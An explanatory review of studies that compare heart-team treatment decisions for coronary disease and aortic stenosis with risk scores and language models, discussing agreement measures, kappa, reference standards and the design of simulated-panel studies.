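# Studies of human and AI decisions in heart teams: study design, interface choices and uncertainty displays

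## What heart teams decide and what algorithms offer them

A heart team is a group of specialists that recommends treatment for patients with complex heart disease. It usually includes a cardiac surgeon and an interventional cardiologist, who works inside the heart and its arteries through a catheter (a thin tube threaded along a blood vessel). Many patients could have either surgery or a catheter procedure, and the team exists so that neither specialist decides alone. Software now advises on the same choice. Older programs are formulas that estimate the risk of an operation from a list of facts about the patient. The newest programs read the medical record and write a recommendation.

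### The treatments

In coronary artery disease, deposits narrow the arteries that feed the heart muscle. Medicines are enough for some patients. The other treatments are percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist opens the artery from inside and keeps it open with a stent, and coronary artery bypass grafting (CABG), in which a surgeon sews in a vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past the blockage.

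The SYNTAX trial compared PCI with CABG in 1,800 patients who had disease in all three coronary arteries or in the left main artery, the trunk from which two of them branch. *10 Years of SYNTAX* (Serruys, Revaiah and colleagues, 2023) reports that after five years, 37.3% of the PCI patients had died or had a stroke, a heart attack or a repeat procedure, compared with 26.9% of the CABG patients. Heart attacks and repeat procedures accounted for most of the difference. Death rates differed by 2.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. Among patients with the simplest disease, the two treatments had similar results, but among those with the most complex disease, 44.0% had at least one of these four events after PCI and 26.8% after CABG. The trial used an early generation of drug-coated stents, so the exact figures are out of date.

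Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The European Society of Cardiology estimates that 9 million people have it. Medicines do not widen the valve, so the main choice is between replacing it through a catheter, usually from the groin (transcatheter aortic valve implantation, TAVI, or TAVR in the US), and replacing it by open surgery (surgical aortic valve replacement, SAVR). Patients too ill to benefit from a new valve can receive medical or palliative care. Doctors initially reserved TAVI for people who could not have surgery. They have now performed it in nearly 3 million patients, according to *Transcatheter valve implantation for aortic stenosis*.

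The difficulty is how long TAVI valves last. In the studies reviewed in *The Evolving Role of the Multidisciplinary Heart Team in Aortic Stenosis*, they held up about as well as surgical valves over five to eight years. That is probably long enough for an 85-year-old, but a 66-year-old may well outlive the valve and then need either a second TAVI valve inside the first, which anatomy does not always permit, or surgery to remove the first, which carries a high risk of death. *International Age and Use Criteria for Transcatheter and Surgical Aortic Valve Replacement*, a June 2026 review, notes that eligibility for TAVI is still growing faster than the long-term evidence.

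### What the guidelines recommend

Guidelines turn all this into age limits. They give each recommendation a class for its strength (Class I is the strongest) and a level for its evidence (A is the best, C the weakest).

The 2025 European valve guidelines lowered the age for TAVI from 75 to 70. According to the *ESC Congress Update on ESC/EACTS 2025 Valvular Heart Disease Guidelines* (2025), they give TAVI a Class I, Level A recommendation for patients aged 70 or over whose valve has the usual three leaflets, provided the anatomy is suitable and the catheter can go in through the groin. The European Society of Cardiology's *2025 guidelines valvular heart disease* (2025) states that this applies regardless of surgical risk. Below 70, the guidelines recommend surgery for patients at low risk, which *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement in Patients Aged 65 Years and Younger* defines as a predicted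 operative mortality under 4%.

As of January 2026, *From Last Resort to Standard of Care* still treats the 2020 American valve guidance as current. The guidance recommends SAVR for patients who are under 65 or expected to live more than 20 years, and TAVI for those who are over 80 or expected to live less than ten. For patients in between, SAVR and TAVI through the groin both carry a Class 1 recommendation, and the patient's preference weighs heavily.

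So the European and US guidelines differ even on ordinary patients. The European guidelines recommend TAVI for a fit 72-year-old with suitable anatomy and surgery for a fit 67-year-old, while the US guidelines leave the choice open for both. Anyone who scores decisions against guidelines therefore has to say which ones they used.

### Where the team came from, and the evidence for it

Heart teams began as part of clinical trials. To randomise a patient between PCI and CABG, a cardiologist and a surgeon must both accept that either treatment would be reasonable. This is called equipoise, meaning that the evidence favours neither treatment for that patient. In the SYNTAX trial, local heart teams screened 4,337 patients and found almost 30% suitable for only one treatment: 1,077 for CABG and 198 for PCI.

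The trials that won approval for TAVI also required both specialists to assess each patient, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, then made the team a condition of payment. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, required in its rule *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR)* (2019) that a surgeon and an interventional cardiologist each examine the patient face to face and write down their reasoning. Its June 2026 proposal to revise the rule allowed initial triage from the chart and required only one in-person examination, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). The final version, announced on 10 September 2026, requires at least one surgeon and one interventional cardiologist at every case review, according to Circle Cardiovascular Imaging (2026), which sells planning software for the procedure.

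Heart teams have had the strongest class of recommendation for coronary disease since 2010, when the European guidelines gave them Class 1 based on Level C evidence. The 2021 American guidelines kept Class 1 and rated the evidence B-NR, meaning it came from non-randomised studies. Riojas, Lawton and Metkus (2024), in *The heart team*, found no randomised trial that compared patients' outcomes with and without a heart team discussion. The cardiologist Sunil Rao also said "There are no randomized data around it" in *Heart teams playing a major role in coronary revascularization decisions*, a Cardiovascular Business report from the 2025 TCT cardiology conference.

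The existing evidence on heart teams is suggestive at best. Riojas and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of Pittsburgh in which a team discussed 180 patients with complex coronary disease. About half had CABG, 36% had PCI and 14% had medicines alone. Mortality at 30 days was 1% after CABG, 8% after PCI and 12% on medicines, and the Pittsburgh group concluded that the team was safe and effective. But a team that steers its sickest patients away from surgery will produce similar figures even if its choices are poor. Another hospital compared the two years before it introduced a team with the two years after. PCI became less common relative to CABG, and major cardiac and stroke events fell, even after the researchers matched similar patients. This is better evidence, but other changes at the hospital over those four years could have had the same effect.

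A study that treats the heart team's decision as the correct answer relies on a procedure that no randomised trial has shown to be beneficial, and different teams can decide differently about the same patient. None of this suggests that heart teams do harm, and pooling two kinds of expertise is sensible.

### One meeting, from referral to patient

Many patients never reach a heart team. A cardiologist who finds a narrowing during a diagnostic angiogram (an X-ray film of the coronary arteries) can place a stent immediately, which doctors call ad hoc PCI. In New York State between 2017 and 2019, this happened in 78% of patients with multivessel or left main disease, according to a study that Riojas and colleagues cite. Hospitals also differ in which patients their teams discuss. Some in Britain and the Netherlands discuss every coronary patient who may need a procedure, while others discuss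 only complex cases. The American guideline recommends a team where the best strategy is unclear. An algorithm that does well on one hospital's cases may therefore be used on quite different patients at another.

*Treatment recommendation based on SYNTAX score 2020 derived from coronary computed tomography* (Masuda, Serruys and colleagues, 2023) uses a 74-year-old man as a worked example. He has extensive coronary disease, somewhat reduced kidney function, and a heart that pumps out 45% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, a little below normal. A typical heart team would handle his case roughly as follows.

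His cardiologist films the arteries, stops without placing a stent, and refers him. At the Erasmus centre in Rotterdam, where the team met for half an hour every day, the median wait was two days from referral to discussion and 12 days to treatment. Before the meeting someone fills in a template with his age, kidney and lung function, diabetes, other illnesses and risk scores. At the meeting the team watches the film together. (For a valve patient they would study a CT scan for the size of the valve, the calcium around it and the route up from the leg.)

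The team then discusses the man's case. The surgeon wants to know whether there is a usable stretch of artery beyond each blockage, whether he has spare vessels to graft, and whether his aorta is too calcified to handle safely. The interventional cardiologist looks at the forks in the arteries, the hardened segments and the complete blockages, and judges how much of the disease stents could treat. Someone may point out that he is frail, which the usual scores account for poorly or leave out. The team settles on a recommendation, records it and sends it to the referring doctor.

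The patient still has to agree to the team's recommendation. He may care more about a quick recovery than about his chances ten years later, and physicians' preferences do not reliably match their patients'. Both the American and the European valve guidelines strongly recommend a formal process of shared decision-making, but heart teams underuse it, according to *The Evolving Role of the Multidisciplinary Heart Team in Aortic Stenosis*. Because the team's recommendation, the patient's choice and the treatment he receives can all differ, a study has to specify which one it compares with the algorithm.

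### Three kinds of algorithm

The simplest kind is a risk score, which estimates the chance of a bad outcome, usually under a single treatment. The American STS-PROM and the European EuroSCORE II both estimate the risk of dying from heart surgery. A low score means that an operation is fairly safe, but the team can't tell from it whether a catheter procedure would be safer or work as well. Risk scores are also most accurate for patients like those used to develop them. A score developed on surgical patients can therefore give misleading estimates for TAVI candidates, many of whom surgeons would have turned down.

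A treatment-comparison model predicts the outcome twice for the same patient, once under each treatment, and subtracts. SYNTAX score II 2020 does this for PCI and CABG. It has two anatomical inputs: whether the patient has three-vessel or left main disease, and the anatomical SYNTAX score, a points total for the number, position and complexity of the narrowings (22 or less is low, 33 or more is high). The seven clinical inputs are age, kidney function, the heart's pumping fraction, chronic obstructive lung disease, disease of the peripheral arteries, diabetes under drug treatment, and current smoking. Researchers built the model on the ten-year follow-up of the SYNTAX patients and checked it in four other trials and a large registry. Its recommendation rests on one subtraction:

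difference = predicted mortality after PCI − predicted mortality after CABG

The result is "CABG better" if the difference at five years is 4.5 percentage points or more, and "equipoise" if it is smaller. The threshold comes from the registry check, where it looked sensible.

The 74-year-old has an anatomical score of 38.5. The model puts his ten-year mortality at 42.7% with PCI and 27.4% with CABG, a difference of 15.3 points. When Masuda and colleagues scored his arteries from a CT scan instead of the angiogram, the PCI figure rose to 45.1% and the difference to 17.7 points. (Their figure legend swaps the two differences.) His case is easy because both differences are far above the 4.5-point threshold, which they also apply at ten years.

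For most patients, the choice is less clear. Masuda and colleagues ran the model on 57 people whom a heart team had already selected for CABG. Using the angiograms and the five-year threshold, the model returned "CABG better" for 20 of them and "equipoise" for 37. At ten years the numbers reversed, with 37 for CABG and 20 in equipoise. Using the CT scan instead of the angiogram changed the five-year result in nine patients. The average five-year difference in the group was 4.7 points, very close to the threshold, so a small change in the inputs was enough to change a patient's result.

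Those 37 "equipoise" results are also not disagreements with the team, because CABG is an acceptable choice in equipoise. The rule has no result for "PCI better" or "medicines alone", although a heart team can recommend either treatment.

The newest kind is the large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT. Given the referral letter, laboratory results and written angiogram report, it produces a written recommendation with reasons. Its advice can account for things that no score includes, such as a patient's fear of surgery, and it can suggest any treatment or further test. But it does not have to calculate a predicted mortality, so there may be no number to check against patients' outcomes. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, and the same record can yield different advice on different runs. Researchers have begun to compare such recommendations with those of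 real heart teams.

### Three questions a study can ask

Agreement between the algorithm and the heart team is the easiest thing to measure, because it requires only records of past decisions. It is also the least informative, because the two would agree perfectly even if both sent the same wrong patients to surgery.

To test whether the algorithm decides better than the team, a study needs a standard independent of both. Patients' outcomes are the natural choice, but each patient gets only one course of treatment. If the 74-year-old has bypass surgery and does well, nobody learns how he would have done with stents.

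A hospital deciding whether to bring the software into its meetings needs to know whether the team decides better with the algorithm than without it. The hospital can't learn this from the algorithm's accuracy or its agreement with past decisions. Specialists can ignore a good algorithm when it is right or give way to it when it is wrong, and even a mediocre algorithm can improve decisions if it happens to catch the few cases the team would have misjudged. Measuring the benefit requires comparing the decisions teams make with the algorithm's advice to those they make without it.

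## What comparisons of algorithms with heart teams have found

Most studies that compare a language model with a heart team follow the same procedure. Researchers take patients whom a team has already discussed, write a short summary of each, give it to a chatbot with a list of treatments to choose from, and count how often the answer matches the team's decision. This costs little and puts no patient at risk, but the results vary widely. The answers of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, matched one team's decisions for 42% of patients and another's for 94%. The model was the same, at least in name, so most of that gap must come from the patients, the teams and how the researchers posed the question.

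### Aortic stenosis

*A study of ChatGPT in facilitating Heart Team decisions*, an early study from 2024, used the cases of 150 consecutive patients with severe aortic stenosis at a Swiss university hospital. Salihu, Meier and colleagues summarised each case in 14 items, including age, frailty, heart measurements, the state of the arteries and two surgical risk scores, and asked GPT-4 to choose between TAVI, SAVR and medicines. GPT-4 agreed with the heart team on 77% of patients: 90% of the 70 whom the team had sent for TAVI, 65% of the 60 sent for SAVR and 65% of the 20 given medicines.

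The agreement figure for medicines is doubtful because the paper's text implies 13 of 20 patients, but one of its tables gives 8 of 20 (40%). If the table is right, overall agreement falls from 115 patients to 110 (73%).

Salihu and colleagues also ran every patient through a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions taken from the European guidelines of the time. The tree uses no AI, and it agreed with the team on 109 patients. GPT-4 agreed with the team on at most six more patients than the tree did, and perhaps on only one more, depending on those five patients.

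A second tree, built from the American guidelines, agreed with the team on just 43% of patients, mostly because of how the answers were scored. The American guidelines leave the choice open for many patients, and the researchers counted all 62 of those cases as disagreements. Where the tree did give an answer, it matched the team in 65 of 88 cases (74%). GPT-4 had to pick one treatment for every patient, so it was never marked down for leaving the choice open. Salihu and colleagues count this decisiveness as an advantage, but a firm answer is no better than an open one if either treatment would be reasonable. Many of the disagreements over TAVI and SAVR did involve patients aged 70 to 80, for whom the guidelines conflicted.

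Other disagreements came from missing information. GPT-4 recommended TAVI for seven patients whom the team had treated only with medicines. Three of them had newly discovered cancers and four had other illnesses that made a procedure risky, but the 14 items included none of this information.

The result is also hard to reproduce. Salihu and colleagues recorded only the first answer for each patient, although they acknowledge that ChatGPT's answers vary. In an editorial on the study, *Can artificial intelligence help Heart Teams make decisions?*, Koch points out that OpenAI adds hidden instructions to each request and keeps adjusting them. ChatGPT's behavior can therefore change even when the name of the underlying model stays the same.

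### Coronary disease and agreement by chance

Migliaro, Celotto and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI-Driven and Heart Team Decision-Making in Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease*, tested GPT-4o on 137 patients whom a heart team in Rome had discussed in 2024. The summaries included the SYNTAX score and surgical risk scores, and the model had to choose PCI or CABG. The physician who put the questions did not know what the team had decided. The results were:

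| | GPT-4o chose PCI | GPT-4o chose CABG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team chose PCI | 28 | 35 | 63 |
| Team chose CABG | 13 | 61 | 74 |
| Total | 41 | 96 | 137 |

(The text of the paper gives 97 CABG recommendations, but its agreement rates imply 96.)

The team and the model agreed on 28 + 61 = 89 patients, or 65%. That sounds respectable until one asks how often they would have agreed by luck. Both chose CABG more often than PCI, so they would match on many patients even if the model's answers had nothing to do with the patient. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

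kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement, imagine shuffling GPT-4o's 137 answers and dealing them out to patients at random. The team chose PCI for 63 of 137 patients and the model for 41 of 137, so both would choose PCI in (63/137) × (41/137) = 13.8% of cases. Both would choose CABG in (74/137) × (96/137) = 37.8%. Together that makes 51.6%, and therefore:

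kappa = (0.6496 − 0.5161) / (1 − 0.5161) = 0.276

GPT-4o's agreement was thus a little over a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The sample is small, and the approximate 95% confidence interval for this fraction is 0.11 to 0.44.

A program that always answered "CABG" would have matched the team on 74 of the 137 patients (54%), with a kappa of zero. GPT-4o, which read the summaries, matched the team on 15 more patients.

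In Ankara, two language models matched the heart team's decisions less often than recommending CABG for every patient would have. Mola, Yıldırım and Gül (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Treatment Decision-Making*, gave 128 patients' details to GPT-4o and to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The heart team had chosen CABG for 100 of them, PCI for 16 and medicines for 12, so answering "CABG" every time would have matched 78% of its decisions. Based on the rates in the paper, o1 matched the team on 89 patients (70%) and GPT-4o on 54 (42%). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17 for o1 and 0.03 for GPT-4o.

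Neither model identified any of the 12 patients treated with medicines. The paper still lists o1's accuracy for medical therapy as 90.6%, because o1 never recommended medicines and so was right about the 116 patients who did not get them. Sensitivity, which was zero here, is the better figure to look at first in such studies. It is the share of patients the team gave a treatment for whom the model also chose that treatment.

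The two GPT-4o studies also had opposite results. In Rome the model recommended CABG for 70% of patients, which Migliaro and colleagues suggest was due to its training on medical literature that historically favoured surgery. But in Ankara it recommended PCI for more than half, including 54 of the 100 patients whom the team had sent to surgery. Training on the same literature can't easily explain both results. The inputs may matter more, since Mola and colleagues do not list the SYNTAX score or surgical risk scores among the data they gave the model.

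*Enhancing Coronary Revascularization Decisions*, by Sudri, Motro-Feingold and colleagues, reports the best coronary result, from a test of two older models on 86 consecutive cases from 2023. GPT-4 agreed with the heart team on 82% of cases (kappa 0.59) and gave nearly the same answers when asked again. GPT-3.5 agreed on 67% (kappa 0.12). Its reported rates imply that about 30% of the patients were in the smaller treatment group, so always choosing the more common treatment would have matched the heart team in about 70% of cases, more than GPT-3.5 did.

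GPT-4 did best when the researchers described the cases in detail, and its agreement with the heart team passed 90% among patients with left main disease, three-vessel disease or diabetes. Agreement was highest where the SYNTAX score was high and both the team and the model chose CABG, according to Skalidis, Simioni and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models in Interventional Cardiology*. Teams need advice least for these patients. At intermediate scores, where the choice is harder, GPT-4 tended to recommend CABG too often, according to an editorial cited in that paper.

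| Study | Patients | Model | Agreement | Always giving the commonest answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salihu and colleagues | 150, valve | GPT-4 | 77% | 47% | about 0.60, from the counts in the text |
| Sudri and colleagues | 86, coronary | GPT-4 | 82% | about 70% | 0.59 |
| Sudri and colleagues | 86, coronary | GPT-3.5 | 67% | about 70% | 0.12 |
| Migliaro and colleagues | 137, coronary | GPT-4o | 65% | 54% | 0.28 |
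| Mola and colleagues | 128, coronary | o1 | 70% | 78% | 0.17 |
| Mola and colleagues | 128, coronary | GPT-4o | 42% | 78% | 0.03 |

Raw agreement and kappa can rank models differently. In Ankara, o1 agreed with its heart team more often than GPT-4o did with its team in Rome, but o1 had the lower kappa. When most decisions favour one treatment, chance agreement is high (63% for o1 in Ankara), and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Kappas from different hospitals are therefore not directly comparable. Publishing the full table of counts would solve this, because readers could calculate every other measure from it.

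### The work of reading the record

In all these studies, people did much of the work before the model received any input. They went through each patient's letters and reports, decided which facts mattered and wrote them down in order.

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how much this preparation contributes. They tested nine language models under four conditions, using the cases of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis from a Berlin heart centre. The heart team had sent 56 of these patients for TAVI and 24 for SAVR. In the first condition, the models received the original German documents: two discharge letters and the reports of the angiogram, heart ultrasound and CT scan. The second added a summary of the European guidelines. The third replaced the documents with a short case summary written by physicians, and the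 fourth combined the case summary with the guideline text. Each model answered ten times per patient in every condition.

With the original documents, kappa ranged from −0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.22. The best model was DeepSeek-R1, and adding the guideline text raised its kappa to 0.40 but did little for the others. With physicians' summaries and the guideline text together, the best kappa reached 0.63. On the scale that Roeschl and colleagues use, this counts as "substantial" agreement and anything from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair". (By that scale the Rome result of 0.276 is fair, although Migliaro and colleagues call it moderate.)

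The models had more trouble finding the relevant facts than applying the rules. In one case, Google's PaLM 2 received the documents and guidelines for a 56-year-old man with high blood pressure and a predicted surgical mortality of about 0.5%. It recommended TAVI, citing severe frailty and previous heart surgery, both of which it had made up. But original documents can also contain useful details that a template omits. For a 65-year-old woman, GPT-4 correctly cited a widened aorta, described in the CT report, as a reason for surgery.

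The comparison probably overstates how hard it is for the models to read the original documents. The physicians based their summaries on the form the heart team fills in for its meeting, and the models working from original documents did not get that form. The summaries may therefore have contained risk scores or other facts that the documents lacked, and they certainly reflected the team's view of which facts were relevant.

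Roeschl and colleagues also programmed the European guidelines as a flowchart. It did better than every language model that worked from the original documents, and the best models matched it only when given both the summaries and the guideline text. The pattern was the same in the Swiss study. This weakens the case for using a language model to choose the treatment, because a simple program can apply the rules without inventing anything once a physician has extracted the facts.

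A language model might be more useful for extracting the data. Garin, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, built a system in which GPT-4o extracts structured data from the clinical files of 231 patients before any risk score is calculated. They aimed to reproduce the heart team's assessment of surgical risk, which is a narrower task than choosing the treatment.

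### Simulated heart teams

Garin, Cook and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to simulate a discussion between the members of a heart team and then reach a decision. They compared this prompt with simpler ones on 231 patients with severe aortic stenosis. They ran each prompt 40 times per patient and took the most common answer as the recommendation. The recommendation matched the real team's decision for 73% of patients with a plain question, 79% with a request to reason step by step, and 94% with the simulated discussion.

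A gain of 21 points from wording alone is large, and it shows how little can be learned about a model from one agreement figure. The gain is also somewhat inflated. The journal version, *Improving large language models accuracy for aortic stenosis treatment* (2025), covers 147,840 queries, which works out at 16 prompts. The best of 16 will usually do better on the patients used to pick it than on new ones, though that can hardly account for the whole gain. The two reports also differ on whether the simulated team was more cautious than the real one. The conference abstract reported a significant lean towards less invasive treatment, while the journal version reported no significant difference for the best prompt.

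Tran, Joseph and colleagues, in *Large Language Model based multi-agent Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation team*, built a panel of separate chatbots with roles like those of a TAVI team and compared it with a mock human team on four cases. The panel took 97 seconds per case and the humans nearly 16 minutes. Four TAVI doctors gave the panel's reports better scores for structure, completeness and usefulness. The doctors were not supposed to know which reports came from the machine, but they guessed correctly every time, so any opinion they held about AI could have affected the scores. Scores for incorrect information did not differ significantly, which the abstract describes as "non-inferior", but four cases are far too few to support that claim.

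Even if a simulated panel of specialists performed convincingly better, that result would not show why. Bokov, Panin and colleagues explain this problem in *AI Consilium* (October 2026), a benchmark of such panels that uses 300 published diagnostic cases from many areas of medicine, not heart team decisions. A panel calls the model many times, and asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer can improve results without any discussion. In one study they cite, medical systems built from several agents were only moderately more accurate than single models, despite processing more than ten times as much text. Telling a chatbot to act as a surgeon does not give it a surgeon's knowledge, and discussion can make answers worse if pressure to agree silences a correct minority.

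In the benchmark's own results, the panel's final reports scored higher than the lead specialist's initial opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. But each final report drew on every specialist's opinion and up to five rounds of review, so the extra computing could explain some or all of the improvement.

A study can deal with this by giving both sides the same amount of computation. Suppose a simulated heart team has five members who each write an opinion and then review the others' opinions twice, and a moderator then writes the conclusion. That takes 16 calls to the model. The control should be 16 independent answers to a plain question, with the most common answer taken as the result. Matching the total amount of text is stricter, because some calls are much longer than others. Another control would keep the discussion but remove the job titles. If the panel beats the repeated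 plain question, the discussion probably helps. If it also beats the panel without titles, the specialist roles probably help too.

Garin and colleagues met part of this standard, since they collected 40 answers to every prompt. But a simulated discussion is longer than a direct reply, and the best-performing prompt also guided the model's reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning alone added only about five points, so length is unlikely to explain the full improvement, though the guidance might.

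### What agreement with past decisions leaves out

The models in the heart team studies are out of date. Skalidis and colleagues advise reading the published figures as historical benchmarks for particular model versions. Newer models would probably do better, especially with long records. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reports that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. This comparison did not test the choice between treatments.

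However, two of these studies left out the option of no procedure, which real teams have, and a better model would not fix that gap in their design. Migliaro and colleagues excluded patients for whom the team chose medicines alone, and Roeschl and colleagues allowed only TAVI or SAVR because their centre receives patients already selected for a procedure. Elsewhere, the models did badly at deciding whether to operate at all. A model that performs well only after someone else has made that decision can't safely advise on unselected referrals.

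No heart team in these studies used the algorithms' advice, because the recommendations came after the decisions. The studies therefore did not test whether the advice would have changed a surgeon's or cardiologist's mind, or whether the change would have been for the better. The time savings are also hypothetical. Migliaro and colleagues estimate that a case takes the heart team 25 minutes and the chatbot about ten, but those ten minutes are the time a clinician spends gathering data, which both approaches need. The saving assumes that the meeting does not take place. Two other trials came closer to real use. The Multivessel TALENT trial recorded team and algorithm decisions separately, and in the AMIE trial doctors reviewed past cases with a language model's help.

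All these studies treat the heart team's decision as the correct answer, so "accurate" and "misclassified" mean only that the model agreed or disagreed with one team on one day. Salihu and colleagues accept that a disagreement need not be an error. Teams also weigh things that have little to do with the patient, such as their own experience with a certain anatomy or the devices in stock, and a model without this information will sometimes disagree for that reason alone. Without knowing how often a second heart team would have agreed with the first, we can't tell whether 77% is poor or about as good as human teams manage. Migliaro and colleagues could not check how much the members of their own team had agreed with one another, because the hospital had not recorded it.

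The problem is clearest with algorithms that do not try to imitate teams. *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR* (2025) describes a program that chooses the valve procedure with the lower predicted mortality at five years. Its choice matched the treatment patients had received only about half the time. Scored the way the chatbots were, the program would fail, even though many of the patients whose treatment differed from its choice would have lived longer with the other procedure if its predictions are right. The agreement rate can't show which patients those are.

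## Deciding what counts as a good decision

A study needs a reference standard to score decisions as right or wrong. Researchers who test a program for finding cancer on scans can check its answers against biopsies. A choice between treatments can't be checked this way, because nobody sees how the patient would have done with the other treatment. Every reference standard for heart team decisions is therefore a substitute, and the same algorithm can score better than the team by one standard and worse by another. This makes choosing the standard the hardest part of designing a comparison.

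### How often heart teams agree

Studies usually use what one heart team decided at one meeting as a stand-in for the right answer. In Beijing, researchers randomly assigned 16 specialists to four heart teams and gave every team the same 101 patients with complex coronary disease. They classified each decision as CABG, as PCI or equipoise, or as medicines or further tests. Kappa between the teams was 0.58. Judging from the teams' totals, two teams agreed on about 74% of patients on average. One team recommended CABG for 45 patients and another for 28.

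Discussing the cases did not solve this. Kappa between individual specialists rose from 0.35–0.55 before the discussion to 0.72–0.85 after it, but each team converged on its own answers. *The Utility of the SYNTAX Score II and SYNTAX Score 2020* contrasts the Beijing result with the higher agreement in the SYNTAX III trial, in which kappa between heart teams was 0.82.

Heart teams also sometimes reach a different decision when they review the same case again. In *Heart team discussion in managing patients with coronary artery disease* (2012), a team discussed 50 patients again after a year, using the same data, and 24% of its decisions changed. In *Implementation and consistency of Heart Team decision-making in complex coronary revascularisation* (2016), a panel that did not know the original decisions reviewed 40 cases after a median of nine months and reached a different decision in 20%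 of them. An algorithm that reproduced every original decision would have matched 76% of the later decisions in the first study and 80% in the second.

Practice also changes over longer periods. *The Impact of a Dedicated Chronic Total Occlusion PCI Program* (Kaier, Hurrell and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 patients with a completely blocked coronary artery whose cases went back to the heart team at a London hospital about eight years after the first discussion. Only three got the same recommendation. The team had first recommended medicines for 13 of the 15. By the second discussion, the hospital had set up a service for opening such blockages, and the team recommended PCI or surgery for all but one patient. A model trained on the older decisions would have learned a policy that the hospital no longer followed.

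Teams can also disagree with the cardiologist who would otherwise decide alone. In *Comparison of Heart Team vs Interventional Cardiologist Recommendations* (Tsang, Schwalm and colleagues, 2020), eight three-member teams reviewed the cases of 234 patients without knowing what the treating cardiologist had recommended. The teams recommended a different treatment for 71 patients (30.3%, kappa 0.478). They disagreed with 45% of the recommendations for PCI and 22% of those for CABG.

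Where the team disagreed with the treating cardiologist, its own interventional cardiologist also disagreed in 80% of cases, so this was not simply surgeons overruling cardiologists. However, the original decisions dated from 2012 to 2014 and the reviews from 2017 and 2018, so changes in practice may explain some of the difference.

### What agreement with one team can show

A short calculation shows why this variation matters. Suppose there are two possible treatments, one of them is better for each patient, and every heart team picks the better one 85% of the time. Suppose also that the teams make their mistakes independently. Two teams then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

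0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

This is close to the Beijing figure. Now score three algorithms by their agreement with one of these teams:

| Algorithm | Right answers | Agreement with the team |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 85% |
| As accurate as the team, but with different mistakes | 85% | 74.5% |
| Copies the team, including its mistakes | 85% | 100% |

When algorithms are scored by agreement with the heart team, the one that copies the team scores higher than the one that is always right. In this example, an agreement rate above 85% would suggest that the algorithm had learned the team's errors.

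Real teams read the same trials and guidelines, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Two teams could then agree on 74% of patients even if each was right less than 85% of the time, so we can't infer how accurate teams are from how often they agree.

### Second teams, guidelines and expert panels

Agreement with a second team is still a useful benchmark. If two teams at a hospital agree on 74% of patients and the algorithm agrees with each of them on 73%, it behaves much like another team. If it agrees on only 55%, something is wrong with the algorithm or the information it gets. The best coronary result for a language model, GPT-4's kappa of 0.59, is similar to the agreement between the Beijing teams, while GPT-4o's 0.28 in Rome is well below it. But kappas from different hospitals can't be compared directly, so a study should have a second team decide on at least a sample of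 its own patients.

Most records of past decisions also don't show how close the decision was. At the Fribourg hospital where Garin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, team members who disagreed discussed the case until they reached consensus, and only the consensus became the reference standard. A case that split the team therefore counts the same as one it agreed on quickly. Recording each member's vote before the discussion would show which cases were close.

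Guidelines give a standard for judging decisions that doesn't depend on which doctors took part. They rest partly on randomised trials, and anyone can apply them to a patient's record. Whether a decision follows them may also matter for survival. *Heart Team/Guidelines Discordance Is Associated With Increased Mortality* (2021) reports on 979 patients in a national survey, of whom 17.3% had a procedure that conflicted with the guidelines. Three years later, 17.6% of that group had died, compared with 8.4% of the other patients, and the difference persisted after statistical adjustment (hazard ratio 2.05).

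That does not prove that departing from the guidelines caused any deaths. The patients whose treatment departed from them were older, had more complex disease and were more often at hospitals without cardiac surgery. A team may have departed from the guidelines because a patient was too frail for the recommended operation, and frailty also shortens life.

Guidelines also leave many choices open. In one study that Tsang and colleagues cite, 29% of the patients whom a heart team sent for PCI were rated "uncertain" under the American criteria for appropriate use. If decisions were scored by their agreement with guidelines, a program that applied the guidelines would get a perfect score even if it added nothing to what the team could look up. Guidelines are most useful for catching clear errors, such as recommending a treatment they advise against.

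An expert panel can weigh things that guidelines omit. Its members read the full record without knowing what the team decided, what the algorithm recommended or what happened to the patient. The panel needs more than one expert because specialists can disagree about the same case. In *Variations in clinical decision-making between cardiologists and cardiac surgeons* (Denvir, Pell and colleagues, 2006), 53 clinicians voted anonymously on six coronary cases. Ma (2022) gives the specialists' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, as 0.26, although Tsang and colleagues quote 0.44 for a series of six cases.

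The voting method Tsang and colleagues used for their teams would also suit a panel. Each member voted alone online, then saw the other votes and could change their own. Only 31 of the 234 cases (13%) needed a face-to-face meeting, either because all three members disagreed or because one objected to the procedure the other two had chosen. Voting alone first makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway the others.

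Even a good panel sees only the record and can't examine the patient. It may also share the heart team's habits. If an algorithm recommends something unusual but better, a panel with conventional views will mark the recommendation wrong.

### What patients' outcomes can show

Survival, strokes and quality of life matter more to patients than whether experts approved of the decision. Judging decisions by these outcomes also avoids relying on professional habit, but the outcomes are hard to attribute to the decision.

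Kaier, Gutmann and colleagues (2015), in *"Heart Team" decision making in elderly patients with symptomatic aortic valve stenosis*, followed 124 patients aged 75 or over, of whom 83 had TAVI and 41 had surgery. About 75% of each group survived for two years, and Kaier and colleagues took this as a sign that the team had chosen appropriately. This is weak evidence, because survival would also have been about equal if the two procedures were equally good and the team had chosen between them at random. The TAVI patients were older and at higher surgical risk, so their similar survival could mean that the team matched patients to treatments skilfully, or that TAVI would have been better for the surgical patients too.

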